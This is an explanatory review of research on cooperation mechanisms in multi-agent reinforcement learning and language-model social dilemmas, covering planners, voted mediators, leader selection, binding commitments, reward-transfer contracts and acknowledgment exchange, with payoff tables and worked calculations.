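*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) combines elements of the two settings. Each participant in its network is also a local resource pool, and the planner again influences cooperation through allocation instead of controlling anyone's behaviour.

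### From people to selfish learners

About seven in ten people cooperated at the start of McKee and colleagues' game, although defecting would have earned them more in that round. The planner could then use these cooperators to influence the others. McKee and colleagues suggest that concerns such as fairness and conformity probably helped cooperation spread, since earnings alone don't explain it.

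Independent learners lack this starting point. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) trained two agents that could choose whether to cooperate and whether to keep their link. The payoffs were 20 times those of a single link in McKee and colleagues' game, and there was no planner. Across 200,000 ten-step episodes, cooperation did not emerge when both agents learned from scratch, however often they could change the link. Making one agent connect only to cooperators didn't help either, because that agent learned to defect too.

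Cooperation did emerge when Ueshima and colleagues fixed one agent's policy to always cooperate and let both agents reconsider the link at every step. The cooperative agent learned to disconnect more often from a defector. When the agents had fewer opportunities to change the link, the partner exploited the cooperative agent and cooperation collapsed. Links can therefore protect existing cooperation, but they did not create it in these experiments.

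This problem would be severe for McKee and colleagues' planner in a group where everyone had learned to defect. The planner recommends breaking every link between defectors. If the agents obeyed, they would earn nothing and have no interactions from which to learn the benefits of cooperating. A planner trained with learning agents might find a better response, but the human experiment provides no evidence of one.

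The experiments are also limited by their length, since fifteen rounds give people little time to work out how a planner behaves. Ueshima and colleagues similarly argue that human experiments usually last less than an hour and so reveal the strategies people already have. An initial effect can also fade. In a common-pool experiment by Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), *From self-interest to collective action*, a default that favoured restraint only temporarily reduced how much people took.

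Koster and colleagues had 40 groups play three games in a row with the retrained planner and another 40 play three in a row with the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, the surplus grew under the planner and shrank under the rule. This is good evidence that the planner's success didn't depend on players being new to it. But three games are far fewer than the thousands of episodes in which a learning agent can search for a weakness.

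McKee and colleagues' planner appears to have one. It has no memory and sees only each player's latest choice, so a player can defect in one round and regain links by cooperating in the next. Suppose a player has k neighbours who always cooperate, loses a fraction d of these links after defecting, and recovers them all after cooperating once. Over two rounds, alternating earns

0.10k + 0.05k(1 − d),

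while steady cooperation earns 0.10k. Alternating is more profitable unless the player loses every link. If the planner breaks half of them, the gain is 25%.

Human neighbours might stop this by refusing to reconnect or by defecting themselves, so their freedom to reject advice could protect cooperation from a flaw in the planner. McKee and colleagues' fitted bots wouldn't provide the same protection, because they decide whether to accept a link based only on the other player's last choice. Training one selfish agent among these bots, with the planner's policy frozen, would test with little compute whether alternating increases the agent's reward.

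## Language-model agents deciding whether to delegate

A language model can read a mediator's rule and decide whether to delegate the first time it meets it, while independent learners have to find out by experience what the mediator does. Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 with *CoopEval*, in which language models play four social dilemmas. Without a mediator, recent models almost always defected. With one, the models captured 69.5% of the possible gain from cooperation on average, but only 47% in the one three-player game. Each mediated game lasted a single round, so the results cannot show whether cooperation would last.

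### A written rule chosen by vote

The mediator in this experiment is a written rule, not a trained policy. It gives one action for each possible number of delegating players. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the mediator might cooperate if two players delegate and defect if only one does.

Each player first proposes a rule. All players then see the proposals and approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Players know the winning rule when they decide whether to delegate or act alone. Delegating is free and covers one move. Tewolde and colleagues included the vote because offering several similar mediators at once would leave players guessing which one the others would use.

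The mediator sees only how many players have delegated, and it must play the same action for all of them. It therefore couldn't send one agent to clean a river while another eats, as a mediator in Cleanup must. It also can't randomise, whereas the mediator that Ivanov and colleagues trained learned to contribute only some of the time when an agent didn't delegate.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. All date from 2024 or 2025. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each model to maximise its own points, and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on to keep it from relying on familiar names. They ran every combination of models three times in each game. Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, so their conclusions rest on averages over many combinations.

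The four games have these payoffs:

| Game | Players | All cooperate | All defect | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2 each | 1 each | A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0 |
| Public goods | 3 | 1.5 each | 1 each | A lone defector gets 2 and the contributors 1 each |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 each | 2 each | Asking 4 when the other asks 5 pays 6 and leaves the other 2 |
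| Trust game | 2 | 10 each | 4 each | The second player can keep the first's investment, for 20 against 0 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both ask 2. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

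### Why delegating can be rational

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can make cooperation rational in all four games. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium s* and another joint move a that every player prefers:

uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i.

They prove that players can then obtain the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with proposals, votes and delegation. In such an equilibrium, every player's plan is a best response at each stage, including those the players never reach.

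The proof works backwards from the last decision, using a mediator that plays a if everyone delegates and otherwise plays s* for those who delegated. If this mediator wins the vote and all the others delegate, a player that stays out can earn at most uᵢ(s*), so it does better to delegate. If any other mediator wins, everyone plans to ignore it and play s*, and no player gains by deviating. Each player therefore has reason to propose the first mediator and vote for it.

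The theorem doesn't rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium here, as in the earlier mediated prisoner's dilemma. Only an experiment can show which outcome the models reach.

The models also have to find a suitable rule for the mediator. Eight rules are possible in the public goods game, and a short calculation shows that full delegation with the mediator contributing is an equilibrium under only two of them. Under both, the mediator contributes when all three players delegate and defects when only two do. If it also contributed for two, the third player would earn 2 by free-riding instead of 1.5 by delegating. In the prisoner's dilemma, only one of the four possible rules works.

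In those two games, delegation is weakly dominant if the mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates. Tewolde and colleagues note that no rule makes delegation weakly dominant in the other two games. In the trust game, a first player that delegates alone would want the mediator to invest if the second player shares and to hold back if it doesn't. A rule based only on the number of delegating players can't do both. In the latter two games, delegating is the best choice only if the other player is likely enough to delegate too.

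### Payoffs by game

Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first four rows below show their payoffs for each game, converted to this scale. In the repetition condition, the same players have an 80% chance of playing again after each round. Under a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions.

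| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods, three players | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.072** | **0.587** | **0.695** | **0.801** |

Contracts beat mediation on average almost entirely because of the public goods game. The two mechanisms perform nearly equally in the three two-player games. The public goods game is the only one in the benchmark with more than two players, so the effect of a third player can't be separated from the game's other features. But mediation's weaker result there is consistent with the earlier experiments with trained agents, in which a third agent created a problem that didn't arise with two.

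Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that language models handle mediation and contracts well because both make the changed incentives easy to understand. He also warns that the benchmark compares particular implementations, and that mediation's success may depend on the proposal and voting procedure.

### Payoffs by model

The models differed widely under mediation:

| Model | Four games | Public goods only |
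|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.868 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.583 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.12 |

The version of Gemini that answered without written reasoning did almost as well as the version that reasoned first, so models don't need to reason in writing to use a mediator well. However, similar games may have appeared in their training data, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this helped in the prisoner's dilemma.

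These figures are payoffs, not delegation rates, and the two do not always move together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.083 in the mediated prisoner's dilemma, although mutual cooperation yields only 2. A model can earn that much while always delegating, because if its partner acts alone and cooperates, a sensible mediator defects on the model's behalf and the model receives 3.

One unreliable player does more damage in a group of three than in a pair. Suppose five of the six models always delegate to the all-or-nothing rule and the sixth always defects alone. In a two-player game, a model that delegates has a partner that also delegates five times in six. In a three-player game, both of the others delegate in only 25 of 36 cases, which gives a score of 0.69. The three best models scored 0.66 or 0.67. The match is partly luck, since GPT-4o sometimes delegated and other models sometimes didn't,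 but it shows that a model can play well and still lose about a third of the possible gain because of the other players.

### Proposals, votes and delegation

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The proportion was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, Qwen3-30B's often failed in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

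A group needs only one sound proposal if its members recognise it. Even if just 58% of proposals in the public goods game were sound, fewer than one in ten randomly composed groups of three would lack a sound one. Most of the lost payoff in that game must therefore have come from the vote or from what the models did after it, rather than from a shortage of sound proposals.

The vote was one weak point. For most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues name mediation in the public goods game as one of two exceptions. Approval voting also lets a faulty rule tie with a sound one if the players approve both, and the random draw may then pick the faulty one.

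GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator, which Tewolde and colleagues give as the reason contracts outperformed mediation in the mixed population. Players accepted winning contracts more readily. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it, and each player then faces a simple choice between actions with new payoffs. With a mediator, a player has to consider what the rule will do for each possible number of delegating players and how many others are likely to delegate.

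When the models cooperated, they mostly gave selfish reasons. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Written reasoning may not reveal what caused a choice, but it fits the models' behaviour, since they defected when defecting raised their payoff and stopped when the mediator had removed that gain.

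### Why GPT-4o randomised

GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant but still gave some probability to the alternatives in order to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a predictable move, but it has no value when the mediator's rule makes delegation dominant. GPT-4o also often justified its choices by the need to explore, although a one-move game has no later round in which to use what it has learned.

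The cost falls mainly on the player that randomises. Suppose a model in the prisoner's dilemma delegates 80% of the time and otherwise cooperates or defects alone with equal probability. Its partner always delegates, and the mediator cooperates only for two. The randomising model expects

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.7,

instead of the 2 it would get by always delegating. Its partner still expects 2, because the mediator's gain when the model cooperates alone offsets the loss when it defects.

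The format of the experiment may have encouraged this. Tewolde and colleagues asked every model for a probability distribution over actions, because language models are poor at choosing randomly. The mediation prompt adds that the final strategy "should include probability for all actions". A model could comply by putting 100% on delegating and 0% on the rest, but a weaker model might read the sentence as a request to spread probability across several actions. Asking for a single action would test this. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o also cooperated about half the time in most of the games without a mechanism, where the stronger models defected.

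### Selection among the models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to better-scoring models. All six models start with equal shares, and at each of 1,000 steps a model's share grows or shrinks according to its payoff against the current population. With their update rule and learning rate, a model with a constant advantage of only 0.05 points over another would end with about 148 times the other's share.

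With mediation, the population's average score rose from 0.695 to 1.000, and all four games, including public goods, reached full cooperation. Without any mechanism, selection lowered the average from 0.072 to 0.021, because it removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. The mediator reversed which behaviour selection favoured. GPT-4o would have scored 0.251 and Qwen3-30B 0.606 against the final populations under mediation, so neither could have increased its share of the population again.

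The score of 1.000 doesn't set mediation apart from the alternatives, since repetition reached 0.992 after selection and contracts reached 0.999. Selection changed only how common each model was, and no model learned to delegate more often. The weaker models' votes and faulty proposals also disappeared with them, and the simulation doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of increased delegation.

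The selection was also among only six existing models, none of them trained to exploit a mediator. This limitation matters less in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game than it did for the trained mediators, because anyone can check by hand that no reply beats delegating to the all-or-nothing rule. An exploiter would do better to persuade the others to adopt a rule that cooperates even when some players don't delegate, and then not delegate. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with fine-tuned agents and tests in sequential social dilemmas to future work.

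### A mediator in a market of 200 rounds

Ng and Shen (2026) applied the same idea to a repeated setting in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods and need the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. At the start, the agents propose mediators and vote on them. They then decide for each trade whether to delegate, and if both sides do, neither can cheat.

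The agents used the mediator in 57.8% of trades. Over 200 rounds, an honest agent earned an average of 1,556 with the mediator available, compared with 1,209 when agents could only communicate. Ng and Shen added agents programmed to cheat after rounds 50, 100 and 150, and the advantage of mediation grew from 13% in the first 50 rounds to 44% in the last 50. Contracts did worse than communication alone, with a total of 1,130, whereas they had led in *CoopEval*. Ng and Shen attribute this to the many steps needed to agree on a contract and to agents breaking 21% of contracts.

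This is the best evidence so far that language models keep delegating when they can reconsider many times, but it comes from one run per condition. Honest agents earned 14% more when the cheating agents were given a supposedly hostile prompt, and the most damaging prompt lowered their earnings by about as much. Differences of this size may therefore be due to chance, including mediation's 15% lead over the second-best mechanism, which let agents change trading partners.

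It is also unclear how the mediator helped. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the trades that agents made without it. They suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating, but the agents also kept records of their partners and expected to meet them again, which gave them another reason to trade honestly. Some agents were programmed always to cheat, so the report of no cheating is hard to explain unless it covers only trades between honest agents.

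The market doesn't test free-riding on a coalition either, because two agents that trade safely through the mediator create no benefit that a third can enjoy without contributing. In that respect, the market is more like McAleer and colleagues' matching game than a fishery or a public good.

### Votes in a shared fishery

No published experiment appears to have given language-model agents in a repeated resource game a mediator that can act on their behalf. The nearest studies let the agents choose other institutions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents that share a resource elect a leader. Only the leader sees how much each agent actually harvested, and the leader opens the discussion with a report. The leader can call out an agent that takes too much, but each agent still decides its own harvest.

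*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) makes the vote more binding. Five agents manage a fishery in a version of GovSim and propose laws, which software enforces if they pass. A law can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, where fishing alone can't support all five, the agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted them down.

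The vote in *CoopEval* was easier because every player gains from the right mediator, so each has a selfish reason to approve it. If a rule saves a fishery at one member's expense, that member has a reason to vote against it, and so do the others if they don't know who will bear the loss. A mediator for Cleanup would have a milder version of this problem if it named the agents that must clean before the vote. Choosing them by lottery after the vote would avoid this, but the rules in *CoopEval* can't express a lottery.

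## Turn order, commitments and contracts as alternatives to delegation

An acting mediator helps only agents that give up control of their moves. Researchers have also tested four ways to ease social dilemmas that leave agents more control: deciding only who moves first, letting agents agree on a joint plan, letting them make contracts to pay each other for cooperating, and having them exchange small rewards as thanks. Published results for all four are favourable, but only joint plans and contracts need the agents' consent. Researchers have tested contracts with eight agents in Cleanup and Harvest, but have tested acting mediators in Cleanup with only two.

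### Choosing who moves first

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Akshay Dodwadmath and Setareh Maghsudi give the mediator one main decision: which agent leads at each step. The leader moves first, and the others reply with whatever pays them best at that moment. Since everyone knows these replies in advance, the leader's move settles the payoffs:

| Game | Leader's move | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
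|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 3 | −2 |
| Chicken | Brake | 6 | 6 |
| Chicken | Go straight | 7 | 2 |
| Chicken | Swerve | 2 | 7 |

Each episode lasts four steps. The mediator learns to maximise the lowest total reward that any agent receives, and its input includes each agent's reward so far. It can therefore pass over an agent that has received more than the others. Since leading brings more reward than following, this gives agents a reason not to get ahead.

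Dodwadmath and Maghsudi isolated this incentive in Chicken with a simplified mediator that made agent A the leader whenever A had earned no more than agent B. Agent A learned to brake on the first three steps and go straight on the fourth. Defecting on the last step did not lead A to defect earlier, because its move on the third step determines whether it leads on the fourth. If the two agents have earned the same amount, braking and then leading earns A 6 + 7 = 13, while going straight and then following earns 7 + 2 = 9.

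To prevent the last defection, the full mediator can threaten to transfer reward from one agent to another after the final step. Going straight gains the leader only 1, so any transfer above 1 makes braking the better choice. With the threat in place, A braked on all four steps. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi describe choosing the leader as a minimal form of control, but a mediator that can also take away an agent's reward has considerably more power.

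The full mediator reached the fairest possible outcome in Chicken with two and four agents, and came close to it in the prisoner's dilemma. It did better than a fixed leader, strict alternation or a vote, where selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader. It also did best in a small gridworld where the leader chooses which resource the group collects next. In the two-agent version, a fair resource gives each agent a reward of 4, while an unfair one gives 5 to the agent that prefers it and 1 to the other.

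Leadership is a weaker reward in larger groups because each agent leads less often. In the prisoner's dilemma with four agents and four steps, each agent leads once under the fairest schedule and earns 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the first leader defects and the other three still cooperate on their turns, the defector earns 6. Passing it over for leadership afterwards does not reduce its earnings, since it was not going to lead again. The near-optimal result with four agents must therefore depend on something else, perhaps the threatened transfer.

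Agents cannot opt out of this arrangement or refuse the mediator's choice of leader. In all of these games, the fairest outcome also has the highest social welfare. Cleanup would be harder, because a mediator designed to benefit the worst-off agent would have to make agents take turns cleaning.

### Plans that bind only if everyone agrees

The Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues lets agents commit to joint moves without a mediator. At every step, each agent proposes a move for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and accepts or rejects the whole set. If all accept, the proposals become binding for that step; otherwise, every agent chooses freely.

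Each agent learns three policies: what to propose, when to accept, and how to act if there is no agreement. Unlike the usual independent learners, an agent updating its proposals accounts for how they change the others' willingness to accept, using either the others' actual policies or its own estimates of them. Training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting without an agreement. Agents can still reject such proposals, so the penalty mainly helps them find better ones.

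In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect when they had no agreement. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while their partner defected. A second test used a line of four squares with an agent starting at each end. Each square an agent advances earns it 1 per step and takes 2 from the other agent, so each earns 0 if both stay at home and loses 3 per step if both advance all the way. Over 16 steps, agents with commitments learned to stay at home, while those using an acting mediator, contracts or ordinary independent learning did not.

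The results with more agents come from a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, averaged over five runs. The last three columns follow from the payoffs and are not in the paper:

| Agents | Plans accepted by all | Measured welfare | Welfare if all contribute | Fewest contributors who each gain | Welfare with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
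| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7 | 3.5 |

These calculations assume that the agents split the pot equally. The paper's formula leaves out this division, but without it each agent would always do better by contributing, and there would be no dilemma.

Even ten agents agreed almost every time, so requiring unanimity was not an obstacle. Welfare, however, fell from nearly 100% of the maximum with two or three agents to 80% with five and 73% with ten, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. The table suggests that welfare fell because the agents settled on plans with about as few contributors as those contributors would tolerate. With five agents, four contributed and gained 0.2 each, while the fifth contributed nothing and gained 1.2. Each contributor could have vetoed the plan, but would then have earned 0.

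Free-riding therefore persisted under the agreement. The veto protects an agent from a loss but doesn't entitle it to an equal share, and the training penalty sets the same low standard. The constrained mediator of Ivanov and colleagues instead discourages free-riding by contributing less when an agent stays out.

One-step agreements also fail when cooperation requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Zhu and colleagues built a game in which one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, so no single-step plan benefits both. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 0.5 per step. A longer commitment window helped the acting mediator in the same way.

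### Contracts that move reward

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, doubt that agreements about actions could work in Cleanup, because no agent would agree to a plan in which it cleans and others eat. (A longer plan that rotated the cleaning might avoid this objection.) They propose rewarding the cleaner instead. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents according to what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract applies for the whole episode. Agents may still take any action, but the contract changes the reward they get for it.

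Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents lose 1 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and its partner then lose 1.5 each, so cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Both agents have reason to sign, because they expect to lose 1 each with the contract and 2 each without it.

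Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the possible contracts are varied enough and all agents observe the full state, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the example above, it could demand a signing payment of 1, which would leave its partner with a loss of 2, the same as without a contract. The theorem also requires a single agent to make all the proposals. If two or more can propose, an agent may behave badly to get a better deal later, and welfare can fall short of the maximum.

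The experiments used much simpler contracts with one adjustable number:

| Game | What triggers a payment | Size of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Removing a piece of waste | 0 to 0.2, paid to the cleaner by the others |
| Harvest | Eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10, paid by the eater to the others |
| Public goods | Contributing less than the full unit | 0 to 1.2 per unit withheld, paid to the others |

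These contracts should be easy to accept in large groups. In Cleanup with eight agents, seven share the payment for each piece of waste removed, so each pays at most 0.029. An agent that only eats benefits if it gets one extra apple for every 35 pieces removed, compared with one for every five when there are two agents. In the public goods game, the payment needed to make full contribution worthwhile rises from 0.4 with two agents to 0.85 with eight, which is still within the permitted range. Each agent gains 0.2 if everyone contributes.

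Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs for each size. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled to find good contracts in Cleanup with four and eight agents, so the researchers developed a training method, MOCA. It imposes random contracts for the first nine tenths of training so that agents learn how to behave under each. It then freezes that behaviour and trains the agents to propose and accept contracts.

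With MOCA, welfare in Harvest and Cleanup matched and often exceeded that of a central controller trained to choose every agent's actions, except in Harvest with two agents. Selfish learners did best there because they had enough space to stay out of each other's way. The controller may itself fall short of the maximum welfare, because it has to search a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. A comparison with selfish learners is more informative, and contracts produced higher welfare than selfish learning in every Harvest and Cleanup group except two-agent Harvest.

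The evidence that eight agents would all consent is weaker. To make learning easier, Christoffersen and colleagues based acceptance during the second phase on two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, an agent that stood to lose from a contract would be chosen only 29% of the time. The main results also measure welfare rather than acceptance rates. Acceptance is plausible because the payments are small and the benefits are widely shared, but the experiment is limited evidence of what a real veto would do in a large group.

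Contracts also depend on a designer who knows which behaviour to reward or penalise. In Christoffersen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation in groups of two, four and eight. When Zhu and colleagues ran the released MOCA code on the same two-agent payoffs, the agents soon settled on mutual defection, which they attribute to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. In Harvest, the designer had already identified eating apples from sparse patches as the harmful act. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator had to learn for itself when to cooperate and when to hold back.

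### Exchanging acknowledgments

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, use neither a contract nor a third party. After each step, an agent checks whether its situation has stayed the same or improved. It can compare its latest reward with the average of its earlier ones, or use its critic to estimate whether its prospects are at least as good as before. If the check is positive, it sends a token of fixed value x to its neighbours as thanks. Each neighbour then adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It replies with +x if the result is positive and −x if not. An agent learns from

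its original reward + the largest token received + the lowest reply received.

The method needs only local information, and agents don't have to know one another's goals. Phan and colleagues report that in three social dilemmas it achieved and maintained significantly more cooperation than earlier methods in which agents reward each other.

However, the sender gives up no reward when it sends a token. Unlike a contract, which moves existing reward between agents, this protocol creates new reward, which the agents learn to value because the experimenters add it to the agents' training reward. An agent rewarded only for apples would have no reason to respond to tokens. The results therefore show how additional incentives can support cooperation, not how agents with unchanged interests would behave.

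Phan and colleagues also ran tests in which agents defected from the protocol and in which communication failed. The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, which pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 7 to a lone defector and −5 to its partner, shows why these tests matter. Suppose cooperating agents always thank each other and accept, while an exploited agent always rejects the thanks. Cooperation then earns 2 + 2x and exploitation earns 7 − x, so cooperation is better if x is greater than 1.67. But a defector can avoid the rejection by not sending thanks or by ignoring the reply. It then earns 7, so cooperation is better only if x is greater than 2.5.

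Lost messages raise the threshold further. If half of them are lost at random, a cooperating agent receives its partner's token half the time and a reply to its own token only a quarter of the time. Even against a defector that follows the protocol, x would have to be greater than 5, which is more than the exploited agent loses. Phan and colleagues warn that if the token is much larger than the game's biggest penalty, agents may learn to bribe others into accepting bad treatment.

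A false rejection can also do damage. The agent that sends it loses nothing, and because only the lowest reply counts, one hostile neighbour can cancel the approval of all the others. Honest mistakes have the same effect. If each of nine neighbours wrongly rejects 5% of the time, at least one does so in 37% of exchanges. Phan and colleagues chose the lowest-reply rule so that a majority could not outvote a single agent that was being harmed, but it makes the protocol sensitive to false complaints as well as real ones.

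### What each mechanism requires

| Mechanism | Whose consent it needs | What must be enforceable | Does it move or add reward? | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting mediator | Each agent decides for itself | The members' moves | No | Who has opted in and what members observe |
| Choice of leader | Nobody's | The order of moves | Yes, at the end of an episode | Everyone's past rewards |
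| Markov commitments | Everyone's | All agents' agreed moves | No | Everyone's proposals |
| Formal contracts | Everyone's | The payments | Yes | Who took which action |
| Acknowledgments | Nobody's | Nothing, if agents follow the protocol | Yes, through tokens | Honest messages from neighbours |

Commitments require as much enforcement as delegation does, because an agent that has accepted a plan can't depart from it during that step. Unlike an agent that delegates, it has seen the exact plan before accepting. Contracts leave agents free to choose their actions, but someone has to observe those actions and collect the payments. Christoffersen and colleagues build the payments into the environment, so nobody can break a contract. The language-model agents in Ng and Shen's market sometimes broke their contracts.

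Requiring everyone's consent prevents one kind of free-riding. If any agent rejects a contract or plan, it doesn't take effect, so no agent can refuse to join and still benefit from the others' cooperation under it. This may help explain why contracts did much better than mediation in the three-player public goods game in *CoopEval*. But unanimity also lets one stubborn or faulty agent block an agreement for everyone, whereas a mediator that acts on agents' behalf can still act for those that delegate to it.

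An acting mediator is more practical than a contract when agents cannot transfer reward. An experimenter can move reward freely between agents in a simulation, but a robot that values clean rivers may have nothing to offer one that values apples. Contracts are more practical when agents can transfer reward but cannot or will not let a third party control their moves.

Contracts have had the larger tests in gridworlds, with eight agents in Cleanup and Harvest. *MEDIATE*, which studies another distributed incentive scheme, uses two, four and six agents in a coin-collecting game and also includes Harvest. In one-shot public goods games, the acting mediator has been tested with 25 agents, commitments with ten and contracts with eight. Zhu and colleagues compared all three mechanisms in the same games, but only with two agents. Their experiments with up to ten agents tested only commitments.
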